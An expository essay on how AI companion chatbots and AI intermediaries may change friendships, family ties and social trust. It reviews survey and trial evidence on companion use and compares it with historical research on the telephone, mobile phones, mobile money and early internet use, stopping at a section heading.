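# How AI companions and intermediaries may change human relationships and social trust

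## Companions, intermediaries and the evidence about them

Conversational AI is software that replies to people in ordinary language, in text or aloud. Most people use it as a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, mainly for tasks and information. A few companies, including Replika and Character.AI, offer characters to talk to. Researchers have begun to ask whether these systems strengthen or weaken friendships, families and trust between strangers. Sociologists and psychologists asked similar questions about the telephone, the mobile phone, the internet and social media.

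Substitution is when a chatbot fills a place that a partner or friend could fill, such as listening to someone talk about their day at bedtime. One American described something like this in a survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026): "exhausted from the day's toil, it is a comforting companion". Substitution need not take anything away from another person, since the user may have had nobody to tell. Another respondent, who said "I have no friends," liked having "someone" to chat with when bored.

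In mediation, two people deal with each other through an AI system. For example, someone who has hurt a friend might let an AI system write the apology. A well-worded apology may help the friendship, but people read apologies partly as evidence of effort and regret, and the friend cannot tell how much of either went into this one.

Instrumental displacement happens when people ask a machine for help they used to ask of each other. For example, a student who wants to cook a parent's soup asks an AI assistant for the recipe instead of phoning home. The student isn't using the assistant for company or to send a message, but student and parent still miss a phone call and whatever else they would have talked about. This is easy to overlook because people wouldn't mention looking up a recipe in a survey about AI companions.

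An AI companion is any chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker built it for that. An AI intermediary is a system that writes, suggests, filters, translates or negotiates in dealings between people. The same assistant can be both.

### Ties, trust and loneliness

Sociologists divide relationships into strong ties, such as kin and good friends, and weak ties, such as acquaintances and former colleagues. Mark Granovetter, who introduced the distinction in 1973, judged a tie's strength by the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the services they do each other. Substitution and instrumental displacement involve different parts of the same tie. Substitution involves confiding, as when a person in bed confides in a machine, while instrumental displacement involves small services, such as providing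 a recipe.

Trust also comes in two forms. Particular trust is trust in a specific person one knows. Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be careful. The ghostwritten apology could damage particular trust if the friend finds out. Generalised trust is affected more by what strangers do. People who suspect that a machine wrote a dating profile or product review may come to trust people in general less.

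Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection, and social isolation is the measurable lack of contact with others. They often occur together, but people can be isolated without feeling lonely, or lonely while surrounded by others. A chatbot could make somebody feel less lonely while leaving them just as isolated, or more so, and researchers would have to measure both to detect this.

Three older hypotheses about how technology affects human contact recur in the research. The displacement hypothesis is that a technology takes time or occasions that would have gone to contact with people. The reinforcement hypothesis is that it increases contact within existing relationships, as when friends who meet on Saturdays also text all week. The compensation hypothesis is that people who lack human contact gain most from the technological substitute. All three can hold at once, for different people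 or different uses of the same device, which is one reason population averages tend to be hard to interpret.

### How many people have an AI companion

The broadest recent figures on young people come from a joint survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, published on 17 November 2026. The survey covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and ran from 28 May to 21 August (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*), and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

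At least four in five AI companion users therefore also have a close friend whom they meet, because the remaining 7% would make up only about a fifth of companion users even if all of them had an AI companion. Online friendship looks similar. According to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the same survey, 37% had a close friend they knew only online, but just 4% had close digital ties and no friend they saw in person. This fits the idea that digital contact mostly supplements in-person friendship, but it does not settle the matter for AI, because a person can keep a friend and still see less of them.

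Users' ratings of their AI companions also varied by country. Gault noted that almost half of Australian users called the relationship high in quality, compared with 12% of Polish users, and that a middling rating was the most common in most countries. A separate survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar overall share of young people with AI companions, at more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

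Estimates of how many adults use AI companions range from 4% to 33%, and most of the gap comes from how surveys word the question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as AI companion users. According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), YouGov screened members of online panels in May 2026 to reach a matched sample of 4,031, of whom 1,000 qualified. People qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes: amusement, sharing experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, talking over feelings, role-play or romantic chat. Many qualified through amusement. The Center found that 66% of companion users had used AI to entertain themselves, while 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

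In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults that asked about each purpose separately, 25% said they used chatbots for fun, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

The two surveys' results are closer than their headline figures when Elon's percentages are converted to shares of all adult internet users. Companion users were 27% of adult internet users in Elon's survey, and a fifth of them had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The 38% of companion users who had asked for advice on personal matters come to about 10% of adult internet users, the same as Pew's share for emotional support or advice. The 31% who considered their chatbot a friend come to about 8%.

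Far more people have tried AI for companionship than use it that way regularly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They found that 33% had, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants rather than products built for companionship. Probably well under a tenth of adults in Britain or the United States regularly use AI for company. The share of chatbot conversations that are personal is a separate measure, and it is lower than the headline shares of people who report such use. Use also varies greatly with age. About one in five Americans under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, according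 to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Figures for teenagers vary even more. The highest comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The survey excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, but its definition, as Robb presented it, included chatting about "anything on your mind" and role-play with characters from favourite shows or books. Only about a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction and relationships. Pew found far lower figures, with about 16% of American teenagers using AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, as Silberling (2026) reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

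A school survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, produced an estimate near the top of the range. Nearly two-thirds of its 5,500 students, aged 9 to 17, used AI both for schoolwork and as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR about asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" before a chemistry test. The JED figure includes this kind of use under stress, though few people would call it companionship. In England, *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025), a survey by the youth charity OnSide, found that 39% of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support, while 6% trusted AI more than a real person.

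None of these surveys measures instrumental displacement. Gallup's comes closest. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice, twice the share who had used it as a companion, but we do not know how many of them would otherwise have asked a parent or a friend.

### What each kind of study can show

Gallup's companion users were also lonelier than other respondents. In a passage Gault quotes, the researchers cautioned that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI may change people's social lives, or that something else may explain both. One possibility is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which the same data showed was especially common among young people without a close friend of any kind. The JED Foundation similarly found that students who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health, but its research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data could not show which came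 first. A survey that questions people only once can show how common something is and what is associated with it, but establishing causes requires other study designs.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with their 2,028 British adults. They prepared five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, which means warm, quick to claim feelings and disclose things about itself, and otherwise likely to invite a bond. Each participant talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later, so the team could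 separate the effect of repetition. A trial like this can show how a style of chatbot affects the average participant within a month, but not what would happen over five years or once all of a person's friends have companions too. People assigned to chat may also differ from people who went looking for a confidant. An abstention trial, which pays randomly chosen users to stop using a technology for a time, avoids this last problem but reaches only users who are willing to stop for the money.

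Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of a measure across people. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and an SD of 10, about two-thirds of people score between 30 and 50. An effect of 0.1 SD is one point, which a person would probably not notice. It moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Someone picked at random from the affected group would score higher than someone picked at random from the unaffected group 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. But if 10% of people score above some threshold for severe loneliness, adding 0.1 SD to everyone's score raises that share to nearly 12%. In a country with 50 million adults, that is more than 900,000 extra people.

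Detecting effects this small takes large trials. A simple trial with about 1,600 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 100 people in each group, the chance is about 11%. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

A panel survey questions the same people several times, so it can show whether a person's loneliness rose before or after their chatbot use did. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data on young people suggest that those with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make matters worse. A panel is well suited to examining a loop of that kind, but something else in a person's life can cause both changes. A break-up in March might raise chatbot use in April and loneliness in June, making it look as though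 the chatbot caused the loneliness. People also drop out of panels, and the loneliest may be among the first to leave.

In a natural experiment, an event that users did not choose changes access for some of them and not for others. Robb notes that Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, and researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, before and after the ban. This would let them study the effect of cutting off users with real attachments, which no ethics board would let them do themselves. But the comparison works only if nothing else changed for the younger group at the same time, and that may not be true here. The ban followed lawsuits that alleged links to teenage suicides, and the publicity may have changed how parents and teenagers behaved. The effects of losing a companion may also not be the reverse of the effects of getting one.

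A historical case study uses company records, newspapers, diaries and interviews to examine how a technology changed life in a particular place. It has no control group and doesn't produce a standardized effect size. A town that got telephones often got cars and radio within the same few decades, so the historian has to argue for which of them caused each change. But the historian can study half a century of use, which is long enough for people to develop manners around a device, for customers to find uses its sellers never intended, and for a generation to grow up with it. Chatbots are too new for anyone to have studied them over such a long period.

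## Local histories of the telephone, 1876 to 1940

*America Calling* (Fischer, 1992), the best-known historical case study of a device for talking at a distance, follows the American telephone from its invention to 1940, by which time most middle-class families had one. Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, asked who got a telephone, why they wanted it and what they did with it. He disliked the usual question of what the telephone did to people. To speak of its "impacts", he wrote, is to use "a mechanical language that implies that human actions are impelled by external forces" (reprinted in The Rumpus' *The Web Is the New Phone*, 2009).

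*Claude Fischer's America Calling* (2013), a reader's blog post, lists five studies that Fischer and his assistants ran. They examined how companies marketed the telephone and where in the country it spread. They wrote social histories of three towns around San Francisco Bay: Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael. In those towns they also worked out which kinds of household subscribed, and they interviewed 35 elderly residents.

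Company letters could show what managers wanted customers to do with the telephone, though not whether customers did it. Advertisements showed what companies thought would sell, and when they changed, managers had probably learned something about their customers. Local newspapers could show when the telephone stopped being a novelty, whether clubs went on meeting and whether shops in the next city had begun to seek customers in the town. For households, Fischer had census and voter records, a cost-of-living study from 1918 and 1919, and data on Iowa farmers from 1924. With these he could check whether families with and without a telephone differed in income, occupation, distance from the town centre or the number of adult women at home. Only the interviews could show whom people called and what they talked about.

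### From errands to conversation

Companies first sold the telephone for business. Doctors and drugstores bought telephones to process orders, and business owners installed them at home so that others could reach them quickly, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016). In a 1909 advertisement, the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, recalled that it "had to invent the business uses of the telephone". Advertisements for home telephones were mostly about errands. Women could order groceries, and men could ring to say they would be late from the office. A 1910 advertisement recommended the telephone for arranging holiday celebrations, but not for calling with greetings. *Why Social Media Is Like The Telephone Circa 1915* (Rourke, 2009) takes these examples from Fischer's book.

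Many telephone company managers discouraged chat. Fischer (1990), in *Gardez le contact!*, the French version of his article "Touch Someone", traced this attitude to the telegraph. The telephone's promoters saw it as the telegraph's descendant and assumed that customers would use it the same way. Managers also objected to long chats because, where customers paid a flat monthly fee, they earned the company nothing extra and kept the line busy. Capacity was short in big cities. New Yorkers made more than three million calls a day in 1919, and an operator took 25 to 30 seconds on average to connect each one, according to Sunday Magazine's *Business Before Pleasure on the Wire*.

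Customers still used the telephone to chat. In 1909, a telephone company manager surveyed how people were using the service. He classed 30% of all calls as "idle gossip" and recorded an average length of 7.5 minutes, Smithsonian magazine reports. The figure is one manager's count of calls he disapproved of. If he classed supper invitations or calls to sick relatives separately, sociable calls made up more than 30%. Something similar happened when AT&T opened a transatlantic service, which its founders expected to carry mainly business calls. An AT&T vice president disclosed that 43% of the calls were social or frivolous, while 25% were business calls between bankers and brokers, Time reported.

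Women did much of this talking. One early critic warned against the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and some businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line. In "Gender and the Residential Telephone", Fischer argued that women used the telephone for their own social ends, although companies had marketed it first for business and second for housework. The historian Michéle Martin told Smithsonian magazine that it suited them because a housebound wife could have company without having to make herself and the house presentable.

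Telephone advertising caught up with social use slowly and unevenly. As early as 1911 a Californian company promised that the farmer's wife "cannot be lonesome with the Bell Service". In 1923 Southwestern Bell decided it was selling something more vital than speed or accuracy, and adopted the line "Your Voice is You". Yet in June 1928 the AT&T executive Arthur Page was still trying to persuade his colleagues to drop the company's stand against "frivolous conversation". In *Public Relations and Sales*, Page (1928) likened that stand to car makers asking customers to drive only on serious errands.

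Telephones also competed with cars. According to Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, telephone managers changed their marketing after realising that more Americans were buying cars than telephones. Page told his audience that the car industry had spent about $120 million on advertising in 1927, against $3.5 million for the telephone industry. His proposed campaign emphasised comfort more than friendship. He wanted people to have a telephone beside the armchair. He described a friend who thought two telephones, one of them in the kitchen, were plenty, but who had about six after the New York company's staff visited.

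Fischer concluded that consumers had made the telephone sociable despite the industry. A conference paper, *Disciplining Telephone Users*, attributes more influence to the companies. Between 1880 and 1920, they used advertisements, printed instructions and corrections from operators to teach people how to behave on the line. According to the paper, this had largely worked by the 1920s, and Americans answered promptly and followed the expected scripts. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the companies taught people how to conduct a call but had much less success in deciding what people called about.

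### Visiting, loneliness and local life

People at the time disagreed about how the telephone would affect social life. In 1926 a committee of the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal society, proposed discussing whether it was harming home life and "the old practice of visiting friends". Some people feared it would bring too much contact. A London writer predicted in 1897 that people would soon be "transparent heaps of jelly to each other", and an American professor complained in 1929 that neighbours could now turn one's leisure into "a series of interruptions".

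Hopes for the telephone were just as large. The newspaper article *Telephones On Farms* (1902) blamed isolation for driving young men to town and credited inventions such as the telephone with drawing people back to the land. AT&T's chief engineer, John Carty, imagined in 1907 that a world telephone system would join all peoples in one brotherhood.

Telephone manners took about a generation to settle. In 1901 the etiquette writer Annie Randall White wrote that inviting someone to dinner by telephone was "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". By the 1920s Emily Post, the best-known American authority on manners, accepted the practice.

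Fischer found little support for the extreme predictions on either side. According to *Claude Fischer's America Calling*, his main finding was that residents used the telephone mostly to keep up with people they already knew. They also used it to arrange gatherings, and so met in person more often. This fits the reinforcement hypothesis and contradicts the fear that calls would replace visits. He also found little sign that the telephone dissolved local community by drawing people's attention towards distant places. If anything, it seems to have helped people maintain small local circles.

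Later research suggests the same. Smithsonian magazine mentions mid-century studies in which people with telephones wrote more letters than people without, although sociable people may have been more likely to get a telephone. In France, Rivière's *Le téléphone* compared the people whom respondents telephoned with those they saw face to face. Respondents telephoned a smaller and less varied group, made up mainly of intimates. Half of that group lived less than ten kilometres away, which Rivière had not expected. The comparison can't show what would have become of those friendships without a telephone.

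Critics think Fischer understated the change. The critique *Claude Fischer's America Calling* finds it strange that he could report more socialising and closer circles of friends and still insist that the telephone had not significantly altered American culture. This dispute is partly about whether the word "change" covers doing more of an old thing. A more serious objection comes from the historian Carolyn Marvin, who told Smithsonian magazine that the telephone "changed people's ideas of social trust". Strangers could now speak to people at home, who had no face or manner to judge them by, and swindlers took advantage of this. A study of local attachment could miss such a change, because people can keep the same friends and clubs while growing warier of strangers.

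The Depression offers a rough test of how far people depended on the telephone. About 42% of American households had one in 1929, but the share then fell below a third and had not fully recovered by 1940. Fischer's earlier article, *Technology's Retreat* (1987), reports that one million fewer farms had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone were disconnected. That comparison starts in 1920, so the Depression may not explain the whole decline on farms.

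Many families could manage without a telephone when money was short, because they could still walk to a neighbour's house or write a letter. They may have cared about their calls all the same, since people who lose their income give up things they value. Each cancellation also left the remaining subscribers with fewer people to ring, which made their own telephones less worth paying for.

### Operators and party lines

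Before dial exchanges, an operator had to connect each call by hand, so private conversations passed through a stranger's switchboard. The first operators were mostly teenage boys, who wrestled at work and swore at customers, according to *A Web Around the World, Part 6* (2022). In Little Rock, Arkansas, a saloon keeper rang the exchange and asked to speak to his wife. The operator, 15-year-old Ashley Peay, replied, "Your wife is talking to someone else." Because he worked at the exchange, Peay knew about the wife's call before her husband did.

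By 1907 companies had dealt with this by restricting operators to a script of a handful of approved phrases, as The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907* describes. One of them was "Line busy", which would have told the saloon keeper what he needed to know without mentioning his wife. Each operator also handled six or seven customers a minute, so she could seldom have listened to anyone for long. But the script did nothing to stop her from hearing calls. Somebody presumably listened in for the 1909 survey too, since it would have been hard to identify idle gossip otherwise.

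In the countryside, the third party on a call was more often a neighbour. Several households shared one wire, called a party line, and a call for one of them rang in all of them. In Iowa PBS's *Telephone on the Farm*, one Iowan recalled that about ten households were on the line and any of them could lift the receiver and listen. Bell's etiquette advertisements of the late 1910s warned customers that they might hear other conversations on party lines, according to *Early Telephone Etiquette*.

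City customers considered the party line a great nuisance, and managers assumed that farmers would agree. They offered farmers "lockout" devices, which made each telephone on a shared wire practically private. Farmers refused them, which greatly puzzled the managers, according to an early account in *social circumstances shape communications values*. People who lived far apart listened in to keep up with the neighbourhood. When dial exchanges threatened the party line, the newspaper piece *Vanishing Americanism* mourned it as a "chatty friendly institution" and called the replacement "unsociable but efficient".

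An eavesdropper can be an intruder or company, depending partly on who is listening. Neighbours on a party line could listen to each other, and everyone knew it. An operator heard customers' calls, but customers did not hear the operator's private calls. Neighbours and operators could overhear or repeat a conversation, but they did not compose the caller's words, as an AI intermediary often does.

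### The limits of the archives

All three of Fischer's towns got the telephone, so he had no control group, and all three were in one region and went through the same war and Depression. If the telephone had led people to visit each other 5% less often, newspapers and voting records would hardly show it, and a historian who did notice the change could as easily attribute it to the car. The evidence makes a collapse of local life unlikely, but Fischer could have missed a slow, moderate change in either direction.

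Reed admired Fischer's work but called the sampling "questionable" because Fischer had used certain documents selectively. Reed also found the comparison between the telephone and the car strained in places.

There is also very little direct evidence of what people said on the telephone. Companies could count and time calls, but calls, unlike letters, left no record of what was said. Much of the surviving comment comes from those who had a reason to write about the telephone, such as irritated professors, etiquette writers and companies with something to sell. People would rarely have had a reason to write about an ordinary call to a sister.

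The interviews fill part of this gap, but they are also biased. Fischer's team spoke to elderly people living in the three towns, decades after the calls they described. The interviews left out people who had moved away for good, who may have had the weakest ties to the town or relied most on the telephone to keep in touch with it.

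## Fieldwork, call records and field experiments on mobile phones

A mobile phone call reaches one person wherever they are, whereas anyone at home might answer a landline. Mobile phones therefore let people keep up their own ties without going through the household. People can also look something up in the street instead of asking a passer-by. Phone companies log who called whom and for how long, which has given researchers on mobile phones evidence that Fischer lacked for the early telephone.

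### Link-up in Jamaica

Horst and Miller (2005), in *From Kinship to Link-up*, describe a year of fieldwork among low-income Jamaicans in a hill town and in a settlement outside Kingston. Much of the hill country had no landlines until shortly before, so many people there were getting their first telephone. By the end of 2004, Jamaica had about 2 million mobile subscribers in a population of 2.6 million.

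The anthropologists Horst and Miller noticed that people often knew exactly how many numbers they had saved in their phones. They asked 25 of these people to go through the list name by name and explain who each person was, when they had last spoken and what about. The lists averaged 95 names, only 13 of them relatives. Men had saved about 125 names on average and women about 75, a gap that Horst and Miller attributed to men collecting the numbers of women they hoped to sleep with. A separate survey of 100 households suggested that people rang relatives more often than some of their other contacts, so counting names understates the importance of relatives.

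Digicel, the leading phone company, reported that the average call lasted 19 seconds. Horst and Miller had hoped to study conversations and were frustrated by how little people said, but they eventually concluded that the purpose of the calls was the contact itself. They used the term "link-up" for this practice. People made many brief calls, often just to ask how someone was, which kept up a wide network of relatives and friends they could call on. People could take offence if someone neglected to call. When 18-year-old Bridgette had not called a male friend for a while, he asked whether she had got rich and dropped him.

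Keisha, a 33-year-old mother with 100 numbers in her phone, had a place at teacher's college but no money for books or uniforms. Two weeks before term, she called 14 people, including former colleagues, a former teacher and her daughter's godmother. Four of them gave her a total of JA$3,500, about US$58. Her sister in Florida sent another JA$6,000, more than everyone else combined, but Keisha could hardly have known which of the others would have cash that week.

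These wide networks existed before the mobile phone. In a study the anthropologist R. T. Smith published in 1988, 51 people, mostly Jamaicans, listed everyone they counted as a relative, averaging 284 names each. Horst and Miller conclude that Jamaicans took to the phone because it suited a way of life they already had. This is close to the reinforcement hypothesis. They also cite research in which people in other countries mostly used mobiles to intensify a few existing relationships.

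Poverty may explain some of the difference. In the rural budget study, about 30% of households lived almost entirely on money from other people. The anthropologist Diane Austin-Broos argued in a published reply that where the economy offers people little, networks like these become a general style of life.

### Mothers who raise children by phone

Filipino mothers working abroad used the phone intensely for a handful of relationships. Madianou and Miller (2011), in *Mobile phone parenting*, interviewed 52 migrants in London and Cambridge, most of them mothers employed as domestic workers or nurses. They then interviewed 53 people in the Philippines whose parents had gone abroad, all over 17 by then. The two groups included 20 mother-child pairs.

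Greta, a mother of three, rang her children at about ten at night, British time, to wake them for school. She helped with their homework and always knew what they were having for dinner. Some mothers spent up to £400 a month on phone bills and calling cards. Overall, mothers felt the phone had given them back part of their role as parents.

Their children were divided about the phone. Grace called it "convenient" for asking about bills and school, but did not think it had brought her closer to her mother. Ricardo lied about being with a girlfriend when his parents rang. Several had parents who were in constant touch but had not noticed them growing up, and who sent toys meant for much younger children. Bea and her siblings got irritated after an hour and looked for someone to pass the phone to. But Bea also told her mother "I love you" on the phone, which would have embarrassed her in person.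 Cecilia thought her own mother had become a more active parent after leaving.

The critical children had mostly been under ten when their mothers left, when calls were still rare and expensive. The contented ones had usually been older, and their mothers had left after mobile phones became common. Madianou and Miller suggest that a gap in contact at a formative age is hard to repair later. That is plausible, but the children who were older when their mothers left also tended to have cheaper calls, so we can't tell how much the phone itself contributed. Mothers also bore more of the cost of calls, because children could seldom afford to ring them. Phone companies reported seven minutes of calls into the Philippines for every minute out.

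Several mothers, including Greta, said they would not have extended their time abroad without constant contact. If so, cheap calls improved the relationship during each month of separation but also made the separation longer. A study comparing already separated families with and without phones would measure the improvement but not the added time apart.

### Sharing the cost of bad years

Economists have measured whether relatives and friends send money when a household is in trouble. Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, studied M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that began in 2007. The sender gives cash to a local agent and transfers the value by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. Sending money cost about 40 US cents, and withdrawing it cost another 1–2%. Before M-Pesa, most people carried money themselves or sent it with friends or bus drivers,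 and some of it was stolen on the way. The average remittance in the study came from about 200 km away, a bus ride that cost roughly $5.

Jack and Suri first worked out what should happen when transfers get cheaper. Imagine three people who have agreed to help each other through bad seasons. If sending money is free, they can even out their incomes whatever happens. If each transfer costs a fixed sum, small gaps aren't worth closing, and the best they can do is often a single payment from the luckiest to the unluckiest, leaving the third person out. So a lower fee should increase both the number of people who take part and the amount of money they send.

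They tested this on 2,282 households, each surveyed twice between 2008 and 2010. The share with an M-Pesa user rose from 43% to 70% in that time, and at least half of households in each round reported a recent setback such as an illness. Stripped of its control variables, their equation is

consumption = usual level + γ × shock + μ × user + β × (user × shock)

where "shock" and "user" are each 1 or 0. The effect of a setback is γ for a household without M-Pesa and γ + β for a household with it. Consumption fell by about 7% in households without M-Pesa and did not fall significantly in households with it. The 7% figure is shaky taken alone, as it reaches significance only at the 10% level, but the gap between the two groups is firmer. After a setback, M-Pesa households were also about 13 percentage points more likely to receive money. It came from more of their family and friends and from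 farther away, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of Mobile Money on Household Financial Resilience in Kenya* puts it in a summary of the research.

M-Pesa users were richer and better educated than other Kenyans, and might have had richer relatives too. Jack and Suri therefore also compared households by how close they lived to an agent. The number of agents grew about fourfold between the surveys, and the company didn't keep track of where they were, so it probably didn't place them near families who coped well. Households with good access to agents again coped better with setbacks. In data from before M-Pesa existed, Jack and Suri found no sign that places which later got more agents had already been coping better. About 24% of the original households dropped out of the survey, which is a weakness. I still put more weight on this study than on most evidence about phones and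 kinship, because the researchers observed the setback, the help and the result.

On 3 February 2008, an earthquake near Lake Kivu killed 43 people and injured 1,090. Rwandans could not yet send mobile money, but they could send each other airtime (prepaid phone credit). In *Airtime Transfers and Mobile Communications*, Blumenstock, Eagle and Fafchamps (2015) used the dominant phone company's records of more than 50 billion transactions over four years. They compared the affected area with the rest of the country, on the day of the earthquake and in the 30 days before and after it. People sent about US$84 more in airtime to the area and spent about US$16,959 more on calls to it.

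The total airtime transferred was tiny, partly because only 1,400 people in the area had ever used the transfer service, but it may have mattered to those who received it. About a third of subscribers nationally had less than one US cent of credit, too little to make a call. About 70% of recipients made a call within a day, compared with 22% normally.

Richer people received more airtime, as did people who had earlier sent some to the person now helping them. Blumenstock and colleagues think this fits reciprocity better than charity. Horst and Miller had looked for reciprocity in Jamaica and not found it. Jamaicans told them that they helped with other people's children because they liked the children or felt sorry for them. The two countries may differ, but people can also give out of affection and still give mostly to those who once helped them. The Rwandan records did not identify relatives,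 so a son helping the parents who used to send him airtime would look the same as a friend repaying a debt. The researchers also could not tell whether the airtime replaced other gifts, and they could infer wealth only from how people used their phones.

### Bounded solidarity

In 2008 the sociologist Rich Ling argued that mobile phones produce "bounded solidarity", meaning that they strengthen ties between people who are already close but make them somewhat less open to everyone else. He starts from the idea that small rituals, such as greetings, shared jokes and gossip, hold groups together. Close friends used to need to meet, or at least both be near a landline, to perform these rituals. With mobile phones they can perform them all day, even while other people are standing next to them. Ling's example is a plumber who arrived at the house while talking on the phone and walked in without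 the usual greeting.

Call records provide evidence on the first half of this claim. In 2014 Jari Saramäki and colleagues published a study that followed the calls of 24 British students for 18 months as they left school for university or work, and also asked them about their relationships. The researchers ranked each student's contacts by their share of the student's calls. One student might make 40% of calls to a single person, while another spreads them more evenly. This pattern, which the researchers called a social signature, differed between students but stayed fairly stable for each of them. Many of their contacts changed during the study, but a new best friend got roughly the same share of calls as the old one had.

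This supports one premise of Ling's argument, that people have limited time and emotional energy, so more for one contact tends to mean less for another. It doesn't show that the inner circle was taking a growing share, but the students had mobile phones throughout, so any tightening could have happened before the study began. Call records also leave out people whom a phone user ignores in person, such as the plumber's customer or someone in a bus queue, so they can't test the second half of the claim.

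Evidence from Jamaica and Kenya suggests that Ling's account of bounded solidarity does not hold everywhere. Jamaicans used their phones to keep in touch with dozens of acquaintances, and some kept adding new ones. Tameka, a 16-year-old, collected 30 numbers in her first week with a phone. Kenyan households got help from a larger share of their network once sending money became cheap. Ling's account may hold best where people can afford long calls to a few friends and seldom need favours from acquaintances.

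### Asking the phone instead of a stranger

People also use phones to avoid needing each other (instrumental displacement). Kushlev and Proulx (2016), in *The Social Costs of Ubiquitous Information*, looked for its effect on trust among about 2,200 respondents to the American part of the World Values Survey. The more people relied on their phones for information, the less they trusted strangers, neighbours and people of other religions or nationalities. Their trust in close others, such as family, showed no such link. People who relied more on television, radio, newspapers or the internet in general were more trusting, so the result can't be explained by people who seek out information being generally suspicious.

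The two psychologists, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Are Cell Phones to Blame for Our Plummeting Levels of Trust?*, suspect that phones are "obviating the need to rely on others". Someone with a map on a phone has no need to ask strangers for directions, and so misses a small piece of evidence that they are helpful. The survey is a poor test of this because it asked how people get news about their country and the world, not how they find their way. Causation could also run the other way, since people who distrust strangers have a good reason to consult a phone instead. That would produce the same pattern, including the lack of any link with trust in family. And in a sample of this size, a correlation of only about 0.04 would be statistically significant, so we can learn little from significance alone about how much phones matter.

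Kushlev, Proulx and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn then ran an experiment to address the direction of causation. They sent people to find an unfamiliar building on a university campus and randomly chose who could use a phone. Those with phones found the building more easily but felt less socially connected afterwards. But the result concerns a feeling just after one errand, not a lasting belief about whether most people can be trusted. To learn about trust, researchers would need to take the tool away for weeks, as in a later trial with AI assistants, and measure trust before and after. Ideally, they would also question the passers-by, who may have enjoyed helping.

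### What each method can pick up

If a mother in London rings her family for an hour every Sunday, the phone company's records suggest a strong tie. Madianou and Miller spoke to people at both ends of such calls and learned that a child might be waiting to hand the phone to someone else. With 20 pairs, they could not estimate how common that was. An experimenter could give calling credit to randomly chosen families and ask about closeness a few months later. That would isolate the effect of cheaper calls, but the trial would probably end too soon to record mothers staying abroad for extra years.

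The methods also differ in what researchers are likely to notice. No fieldworker would have detected US$84 of extra airtime across a whole district, and the earthquake's timing let Blumenstock and colleagues attribute the rise to the disaster. But an analyst who judged ties by minutes of talk would probably have dismissed most of Jamaica's 19-second calls as trivial. Horst and Miller understood them because they had watched people like Keisha work through their lists when they needed money.

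## Panels, natural experiments and abstention trials on the internet and social media

In 1995 and 1996, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, then followed them through their first one to two years online. Few of the families' friends or relatives had internet access. Software logged each person's hours online, emails and website visits. Participants answered questionnaires before and after about family, friends, loneliness and mood.

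*Internet paradox* (1998) reported the first results, from 169 people in 73 households. They used the internet extensively to communicate, which should have helped their relationships, but heavier users came to talk less with their families at home, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. The New York Times put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", according to a reference book from ABC-CLIO.

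The declines were small, and the study had no control group. Every family got a computer, so the researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a bad year could still have led someone both to use the internet more and to become lonelier.

### The harm fades

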